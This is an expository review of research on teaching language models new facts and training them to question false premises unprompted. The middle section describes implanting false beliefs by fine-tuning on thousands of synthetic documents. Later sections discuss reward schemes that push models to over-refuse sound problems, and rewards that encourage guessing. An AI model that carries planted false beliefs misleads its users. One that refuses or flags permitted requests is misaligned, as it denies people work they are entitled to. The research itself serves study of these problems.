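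Qwen 2.5 models with at least 3 billion parameters usually answered questions well when the news was in the prompt, but poorly after fine-tuning on the news item alone. The researchers therefore had each model read the news and write its own training material: paraphrases, implications, or questions with answers. With a 14-billion-parameter model, paraphrases didn't help, implications did, and questions with answers worked best. In maths and coding, the larger models then did almost as well as with the news in the prompt.

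The format of the study material mattered a great deal. When Park and colleagues placed the news item before each question and answer in the training text, the models learned almost nothing. They argue that a model can predict the answer from the news just above it, so it doesn't need to store anything. Ordinary training text may have the same drawback, because textbooks and scientific papers often state a fact and then apply it a few lines later.

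A model can also learn to write better study material. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, took Deductive Closure Training's idea of listing implications and added a reward. Their model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote several lists of implications for a passage. Each list trained a separate copy of the model, which then answered questions about the passage without seeing it. The researchers trained the model to write more lists like the one that produced the best copy. These are the shares of questions answered correctly:

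| Study material | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the model's own implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and the model's implications after reward training | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training the model on the passage alone taught it almost nothing it could use. However, these questions mostly test recall of facts stated in the passage, and the reward training seems to have led the model to write lists of simple facts. The gains therefore reflect better recall more than better use of consequences. The model also gradually forgot earlier passages as it was trained on new ones.

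The same caution applies to *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (Lin, Berges and colleagues, 2025), in which models chose their own ways of studying a document. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 66% on factual questions based on Wikipedia, about four times the score from ordinary fine-tuning.

*From Memorization to Absorption* (Hou, An and colleagues, 2026) tested consequences more directly. In one example, a document states that a marine biologist was born in 1962 and became director of an institute in 2008. The model later has to give his age when he became director, 46, without access to the document. This is almost the same subtraction as in the grandmother example, except that here the model is asked for the result.

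Their method starts with fine-tuning on simple questions about each sentence. The model then writes broader questions about the whole document, answers them from memory, and learns from the attempts that score well. A model that has barely learned a fact may never produce a good attempt, so the researchers add the correct answer to each group of attempts. They report that, on questions that required inference, the method substantially outperformed fine-tuning, and that it did about as well on simple recall.

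It is hard to know which consequences of a fact a model has already seen in its original training data. *AutoDataBench* (2026) largely avoids this problem by using Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model whose original training used only English text published before 1931. In the benchmark, other models write study material to teach Talkie later facts, and Talkie is tested on 1,000 of those facts, 100 from each decade. Since such a model has not read about the Second World War, researchers could control which of the war's consequences it studies and test it on the rest.

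### Teaching a false fact with thousands of documents

The strongest evidence that training a model on a fact can make its other answers consistent with that fact comes from experiments with false facts. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to make models treat 24 false claims as real knowledge. One was that bakers normally bake cakes at 450°F (about 230°C), when the usual temperature is 350°F (about 175°C).

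For each claim, the researchers wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true, then had a language model write about 40,000 documents based on it, such as news articles, academic papers and textbook passages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The documents for one claim totaled about 20 million tokens and cost about $80 to generate.

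The researchers then looked for the false temperature in tasks that did not ask about it, such as writing code for a smart oven, describing safety procedures in commercial bakeries and estimating a bakery's budget for maintaining its equipment. The fine-tuned model usually answered in line with the false claim, even when the task was several steps removed from it. A model altered with AlphaEdit, a direct editing method, mostly did not apply the claim in these tasks. A persuasive prompt also led the model to apply the claim across tasks, but the model often abandoned it when challenged.

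When Slocum and colleagues used more kinds of document while keeping the total at 40,000, the model's answers to direct questions hardly changed, but its answers about indirect consequences moved much further towards the false claim. A developer who wants a model to use a fact widely should therefore describe the fact in many settings instead of rewording the same statement.

The experiment doesn't show how much the model inferred, because the descriptions included likely implications of each claim, and some of the documents may have stated the consequences that the researchers later tested. The experiment is better evidence that varied text can teach a model consequences than that a model derives them from the fact alone.

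It also shows that a model's existing knowledge does little to protect it from a false claim in its training data. In one test, Qwen3-32B recalled that 350°F is common advice and still recommended 450°F. Longer reasoning, up to about 1,200 tokens, did little to change the implanted beliefs. If a user gave such a model a correct recipe, an implication check could make matters worse, because the model would compare the recipe with the false temperature and might wrongly flag the recipe as mistaken.

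Ordinary fine-tuning trains a model on new text without comparing it with what the model has already learned. Deductive Closure Training makes that comparison, but only when the developer has not specified in advance that the seed text is true.

The most absurd claims were harder to implant. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticize a text that contained it. Across the 24 claims, the probability the model assigned to a claim before training explained roughly 60% of the variation in how well the training worked. A model's existing knowledge therefore offers some protection against absurd claims, but much less against plausible false ones.

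### Why study material can never be complete

Each consequence of a fact can have further consequences, with no natural stopping point. Cohen and colleagues limited their tests to two hops from the edited fact because the number of implied changes can grow very large. Deductive Closure Training covers only the direct implications of each seed. Its accuracy on MQuAKE was lower with 1,000 edits than with 100.

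Even the grandmother's story is one of a huge number of similar claims. To cover every statement of the form "someone who turns 80 in 2026 is too young to remember the end of the Second World War", with 10,000 historical events, 50 possible ages and 10 possible current years, a developer would have to label 5 million combinations as possible or impossible. None of those labels would help the model check a user's claim that their great-uncle met Churchill, or the claim about Austen's train.

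A false claim can also leave some of its consequences undecided. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, the Earth's year might be a different length, or something else might keep it the same. Slocum and colleagues wrote long descriptions partly to settle such questions. Other consequences depend on facts that don't yet exist during training, such as who will be prime minister when the user writes.

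A developer may not have to cover every combination of facts. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained a tiny network on an invented world, and it could combine facts in new ways if its training had used each fact in some two-hop question. The result covers only two hops, but if large models learn similarly, the amount of study material would grow with the number of facts rather than the far larger number of pairs. At $80 per fact, documents on a million facts would still cost $80 million, although simple practice questions should be much cheaper than 40,000 documents.

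More study material also doesn't ensure that a model will use what it has learned when it encounters a false claim. The smart oven task comes closest to testing this, because the model applied its fact without being asked about baking temperatures. But code for an oven needs a temperature, so the task prompted the model to recall one. The grandmother's message contains no such prompt, so a model could have studied that nobody born in 1946 remembers the end of the war and still write the interview questions.

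## Training a model to check without being told

Deductive Closure Training and similar methods give a model more facts to check claims against. A developer can also train the habit of checking, for example by showing the model false premises along with replies that challenge them. The developer hopes the model will then challenge other false premises, even when the request doesn't mention checking.

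### Learning from examples

Hu, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Won't Get Fooled Again*, tried this with FalseQA, a set of 2,365 false-premise questions. Twenty people wrote the questions, then changed each one as little as possible to make a version with a true premise. For example, a request for software developed by Edison became a request for software developed by Bill Gates.

Hu and colleagues first asked five models of the time, including GPT-3, whether tigers' eggs are bigger than chickens' eggs. All five answered as if tigers lay eggs, but four answered no when asked directly whether they do. From examples like this, Hu and colleagues concluded that models already had the knowledge to reject such questions and only needed to be trained to use it. The fifth model, Macaw, answered that tigers do lay eggs. After fine-tuning on other FalseQA questions, it answered that they don't, so it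 may already have had the fact but failed to recall it.

These are the results for the largest Macaw model, with 11 billion parameters:

| Fine-tuning | False premises challenged | Matched sound questions challenged | Ordinary science questions challenged |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 1% | 0% |
| FalseQA | 89% | 15% | 13% |
| FalseQA and ordinary questions | 86% | 12% | 1% |

The rates for matched questions are calculated from the paper's precision and recall figures. Training on FalseQA alone made the model challenge many sound questions and give worse answers to the rest. Its F1 score on the science questions fell from 55 to 32. Mixing some ordinary questions into the training, a technique called replay, raised the score to 49 and nearly eliminated false alarms on the science questions.

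But replay hardly reduced false alarms on the matched questions, which differ from the false-premise ones by only a few words. The model may have learned partly to recognize the style of FalseQA, where half the questions have false premises, and to flag questions less often when they looked like ordinary science questions.

After training on only 256 pairs of questions, without replay, the model challenged 81% of the false premises. However, many FalseQA premises are obviously absurd, and Hu and colleagues noted that ChatGPT, then newly released, already handled such questions well.

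Fine-tuning helped less with the unreasonable maths problems, such as the one in which Zaid gives away more money than he has. Ma and colleagues trained two small models on replies that briefly explained the flaws in some of these problems, then tested them on others. Qwen2.5-7B's score on flawed problems rose from 41.1 to 49.0 out of 100, and Qwen2.5-3B's from 34.9 to 46.3. Accuracy on sound problems fell by 0.3 percentage points for the 7B model and 3.4 for the 3B model.

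Telling the 7-billion-parameter model to solve the problems "with criticism" raised its score from 43.6 to 66.9. This test used a larger set of questions, so the two results aren't directly comparable, but the instruction seems to have helped about three times as much as the fine-tuning. The model could evidently detect many flaws that it still ignored after fine-tuning.

### Why rewarding correct answers doesn't teach a model to object

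Reasoning models owe much of their skill to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, and a program compares each final answer with an answer key. A correct answer earns 1 and anything else earns 0. Training then makes the better attempts more likely. In one common method, the size of the push depends on

advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

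Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a sound problem. Four are correct, three are wrong, and in the other the model objects that the problem lacks information. The rewards have a mean and standard deviation of 0.5, so each correct attempt has an advantage of +1 and each of the others −1. Training therefore discourages the objection as much as it discourages a wrong answer.

Giving no reward for an objection is reasonable when the problem is sound, because the objection is mistaken. But if every training problem is sound, the model never sees one where objecting would earn reward. It can still learn to recheck its own arithmetic, which earns more reward, but it has no reason to question the problem. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) points out that this kind of reward also encourages guessing, since a guess might earn 1 and admitting uncertainty can't.

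### What happens to objections during reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer. Some have false premises, and others leave out a necessary detail, such as a dog's weight in a question about how much medicine to give it. A model succeeds if it expresses uncertainty, points out the problem or declines to answer.

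In a comparison of two open reasoning models with the ordinary chat models they were built from, reasoning training reduced appropriate abstention by 24% on average. Abstention fell even in maths and science, where the training had improved accuracy. Giving one of the models a larger reasoning budget made it more accurate, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse.

Tulu 3 provides more direct evidence about reinforcement learning, because its developers published a copy of the model after each stage of training. The earlier stages, which used example replies and human preferences, mostly improved abstention. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then reduced it. Training on example replies, however, sharply reduced abstention on questions with missing details. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples included few such questions.

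Their results depend on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, to classify each reply as an abstention or not, and its labels matched human labels 88% of the time. The tested models date from 2024 and early 2025.

Fan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Missing Premise exacerbates Overthinking*, removed one necessary number from each of 582 school maths problems. These are some of the results:

| Model | Tokens, sound problem | Tokens, flawed problem | Declined or asked, flawed problem | Declined or asked, sound problem |
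|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 212 | 202 | 46.9% | 0.5% |
| o1 | 348 | 838 | 55.7% | 0.3% |
| o3-mini | 384 | 1,516 | 23.7% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1,226 | 3,246 | 16.5% | 0.2% |

The last three are reasoning models. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 16 times as much as GPT-4o about the flawed problems and objected about a third as often. When asked only "What is the value of a?", it reasoned for thousands of tokens and answered 2. But o1 did better than GPT-4o, so reasoning training doesn't always have this effect.

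The reasoning models often noticed early that something was missing, then kept rereading the question and guessing what the user meant. Kirichenko and colleagues also found doubts in models' written reasoning that did not appear in the final answers, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable. In such cases, training has to change how the model responds to a problem it has already noticed.

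### Rewarding objections

The obvious remedy is to include flawed problems in the training and reward the model for objecting to them. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, trained four small models on competition maths. After training on only sound problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 8% of a separate set of unanswerable problems, down from 30% before. When they replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable ones, it refused 85% of that separate set. Its accuracy on school maths was then 85%, compared with 90% after training on only sound problems.

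The model earned 1 for solving a sound problem or for answering "I don't know" to a flawed one, and 0 otherwise. Suppose it judges that a problem has a probability q of being flawed, and it could solve a sound problem of that kind with probability a. Answering earns (1 − q) × a on average and refusing earns q, so refusing pays when

q > a / (1 + a)

The model should refuse an easy problem (a = 0.9) only if it is at least 47% sure the problem is flawed, but it should refuse a hard one (a = 0.25) if it is at least 20% sure. The reward therefore encourages the model to refuse hard problems on weaker evidence, even though difficulty doesn't make a problem flawed.

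Shi and colleagues also report that the training carried over from maths to factual questions. On questions with no known answer, such as where all aliens are located, the same model refused to answer 99% of the time, compared with 9% after training on sound problems alone. But they didn't test it on factual questions that do have answers, so it may have learned to answer "I don't know" to anything other than maths.

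Every question in the experiment also came with an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer. The training taught the models to use an option given in the prompt, which is easier than objecting without any instruction to do so.

"I don't know" is also a poor reply to someone who has left out a number. Tong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Condition or Abstain*, gave different rewards to five kinds of reply to a flawed problem:

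- 1.0 for asking for the missing information
- 0.6 for giving a formula that includes the unknown quantity
- 0.3 for declining to answer
- −0.3 for stating an assumption and answering
- −1.0 for inventing the missing information without mentioning it

The test used 274 flawed problems and a score based on the same five kinds of reply. Training on sound problems alone lowered Qwen3-8B's score from 22.8 to 8.7 and Qwen3-14B's from 29.2 to 5.3. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose slightly, from 3.3 to 6.2, but it had started too low to fall much. When about 30% of the training problems were flawed and training used the graded rewards, Qwen3-8B scored 51.7, Qwen3-14B scored 57.2 and Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.6.

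Most of this gain came from learning to refuse. A simpler reward that gave credit only for refusing produced scores of 48.7, 49.4 and 51.3. The comparison also favors the graded reward, because the test scores replies by the same categories as that reward. Early in training, the models learned to refuse. They learned more gradually to ask for information or give a formula.

In a smaller experiment, Tong and colleagues varied the share of flawed problems:

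| Flawed problems in training | Score on flawed problems | Accuracy on school maths | Accuracy on competition maths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 28.3 | 92.5% | 63.3% |
| 30% | 43.8 | 90.1% | 60.8% |
| 50% | 53.2 | 82.1% | 52.6% |

Going from 30% to 50% raised the score on flawed problems by 9 points but lowered accuracy on both kinds of sound problem by about 8 points. On broader tests, the main 8-billion-parameter model matched one trained only on sound problems in one case (59.0 for both) and scored slightly lower in another (53.7 against 56.0).

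These experiments show that rewards can make models object much more often. But the flaws were in the problems themselves, so a model could find them without recalling facts about the world, which it would have to do to catch the error in the grandmother's message.

### Training a model to judge its own solutions

Another approach rewards a model for telling right answers from wrong ones. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, had small Qwen models solve maths problems and then judge whether their solutions were correct. The models earned a reward only for correct judgements. Half of the solutions in each batch were right and half were wrong, so approving every solution earned no more reward than guessing.

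They then tested how accurately the models judged solutions written by a different model:

| Model | Before training | After training to solve problems | After training to judge solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve problems doesn't make a model better at checking solutions. The results for the two smaller models support this, but the largest model improved at checking almost as much from learning to solve problems as from learning to judge solutions.

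Learning to judge also taught the models to solve problems. Across six maths tests, the largest model averaged 38.4% after training only to judge, compared with 38.9% after training to solve. The version trained to judge used about a quarter as many tokens, possibly because it did less needless rechecking.

It is unclear whether this skill extends to users' claims. The models learned to judge another model's work, so they weren't just recognizing their own mistakes. But the reported tests cover only maths, and in the verification tests the models were told to judge a solution.

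The answer key is also reliable only if each problem is sound. In the problem where Jones supposedly sells 14 items for $3 each, a key based on that price would list $42 as correct, and a model trained with it would learn to approve that answer. Researchers could use the same method with a mix of true and false claims instead of solutions. That would train a model to judge claims when asked, but the model might still not check them unprompted.

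### How often models reject nonsense

BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, tests whether models object to meaningless questions without being told to check them. Its second version has 100 questions on software, finance, law, medicine and physics that use real technical terms in meaningless ways. One is about the "fiduciary intensity" of parts of a company board's resolution, though no such legal concept exists.

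Three models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) judge whether each reply clearly rejects the nonsense, partly recognizes it or accepts it. Arena, a platform for comparing AI models, reports results for 88 configurations, meaning models with different amounts of reasoning. The rate of clear pushback ranges from 2% to 91%:

| Model | Clear pushback |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91% |
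| Qwen 3.5 | 78% |
| Grok 4.20 (several agents) | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37% |
| o3 | 26% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 13% |
| GPT-4o mini | 2% |

The results date from early 2026, so they don't cover the leading models of late 2026. Scores rose sharply between generations of Claude, from 43% for Claude Opus 4.1 to 79% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was released soon afterwards. Arena also gives Sonnet 4.5's score as 74%, perhaps for a different reasoning setting. Size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, since DeepSeek V3.2 has more parameters than Qwen 3.5 but scored far lower. Arena infers that models can be trained to detect nonsense, which is plausible, but the results don't show what Anthropic changed.

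Ashita Orbis' *BullshitBench v2*, a critique based on 8,000 of the replies, connects Claude's high scores to Anthropic's stated aim that Claude should correct people even when they won't like it. But the critique traces that aim to a 2024 post, well before Opus 4.1 scored 43%, so the aim alone can't explain the jump. Kimi, DeepSeek and MiniMax models, which Anthropic says were trained on large numbers of Claude's replies, did no better than unrelated models, so imitating Claude's ordinary replies apparently didn't teach them to check without being told.

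More reasoning often didn't help. Ashita Orbis compared 25 pairs of configurations of the same models and found that reasoning improved the score in 8, lowered it in 11 and made no clear difference in 6. Arena suggests that reasoning training teaches models to solve whatever problem they get. Another explanation, from the critique, is that reasoning made many models write longer replies, and the scoring rules penalize replies in which the answer outweighs the objection. Reply length and score were only moderately correlated (−0.38).

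The main criticism of the benchmark is that it rewards a style of refusal as well as the ability to notice nonsense. For example, Gemini 2.0 Flash pointed out that "fiduciary intensity" is not a standard legal term, then invented a way to score it. All three judges gave the reply a zero. About 6% of the replies with the lowest rating contained an explicit sign that the model had noticed the nonsense.

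The scoring rule is defensible, because a user who gets a detailed scoring system may well use it and forget the warning. But the results measure how often models clearly object, not how often they detect a problem. The judges are also imperfect, since they disagreed on 30% of the replies and the GPT judge scored OpenAI's models higher than the other two judges did.

A more serious problem is that all 100 questions are nonsense, so the results don't show how often Claude Sonnet 4.6 would reject a real but obscure legal concept. A second set of 100 questions, each with a real term in place of the meaningless one, would measure this.

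### What a better training signal would need

Training data for routine checking should pair each sound request with an unsound one that is as similar as possible. For example, the grandmother's message could appear once with her age as 80 and once as 90. If the unsound requests differ in style from the sound ones, a model can learn to object to the style, as Macaw may have done with FalseQA.

Both versions should ask for something else, such as interview questions, without mentioning errors or offering "I don't know" as an option. Otherwise, the training doesn't teach the model to check without being told. In RPCBench, the test of flawed requests for recommendations, Chen and colleagues found that models mainly struggled to detect flaws. Once models detected a flaw, they usually located it and responded to it well. Most of the reward should therefore depend on detecting the flaw.

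Training should penalize false alarms, so a model should lose reward for challenging the 90-year-old's story. It should earn the full reward for challenging the 80-year-old's story only if it identifies the actual contradiction. The grader also needs to be told which version it is grading, to avoid the mistake GPT-5.4 made on CORE-100.

The reward also has to cover how the model responds after it challenges a claim, because the user may push back. *ReCrit* (2026) trains models to handle criticism of their answers by rewarding them for correcting a wrong answer and penalizing them for abandoning a right one under unsupported pressure. This made two small models more accurate after criticism, but only on science questions with definite answers. A similar reward could teach a model to drop its objection if the grandmother turns out to be 90, but not just because the user insists.

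The training problems need to vary in subject and in kind of flaw. Tong and colleagues compared training on equal amounts of flawed problems from three sources. Problems made by their own method, which they also used to make the test, gave a score of 51.7, those from Shi and colleagues gave 47.4, and those from a third source gave only 15.4. A model can evidently learn to notice some kinds of flaw without learning to notice others.

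A fair test would leave entire kinds of implication out of the training data. Researchers could train a model on impossible dates and family relationships, then test it on speeds, prices and physical limits. If the model objected only to impossible dates, it would have learned a useful rule about dates but not a general habit of checking.

The share of flawed requests in training also affects how often the model raises false alarms. If 30% of the training requests are flawed, but only about 13% of real questions contain a false presupposition, the model will learn to flag too many sound requests. Evidence that makes a flaw 50% likely in training makes it only about 26% likely in ordinary use. Developers can use more flawed examples to speed up learning, but they then have to correct for the mismatch, for instance by penalizing false alarms more heavily.

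### When a check is worth its cost

Even a well-trained model shouldn't check every claim at length. A check is worth making if its expected benefit exceeds its expected cost:

p × h × L > (1 − p) × f × A + c

Here p is the probability that the claim is false, h is the chance that the check catches a false claim, and L is the harm that catching it prevents. f is the chance that the check leads the model to challenge a true claim, A is the harm from such a challenge, and c is the time and computing the check takes.

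Suppose 13% of claims are false, and a check catches 80% of the false ones but also challenges 10% of the true ones. Suppose also that a needless challenge does 1 unit of harm, a missed error does L units, and running the check counts as 0.02 units. On average, the check prevents 0.13 × 0.8 × L = 0.104L units of harm per claim and adds 0.87 × 0.1 + 0.02 = 0.107. The check is worthwhile if a missed error does at least slightly more harm than a needless challenge. If only 2% of claims are false, a missed error has to do more than seven times as much harm as a needless challenge.

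In this example, false alarms do most of the harm, so making checks more accurate would help more than reducing the effort they take. This changes if an extra check doesn't risk bothering the user. *Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (2026) trains agents that gather evidence before they answer. In one of its examples, answering too early earns a reward of −7.42, while an unnecessary extra step leads only to a small time discount. A model that looks up a date in the background is in a similar position, provided it challenges the user only when the date contradicts the claim.

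The hardest quantity to estimate is p, because the model needs it before checking. A quick scan for risky combinations, such as an age next to a historical event or a time next to a distance, could help. The model would then check the grandmother's message because it mentions both her age and the end of the war, even though nothing in it looks wrong.
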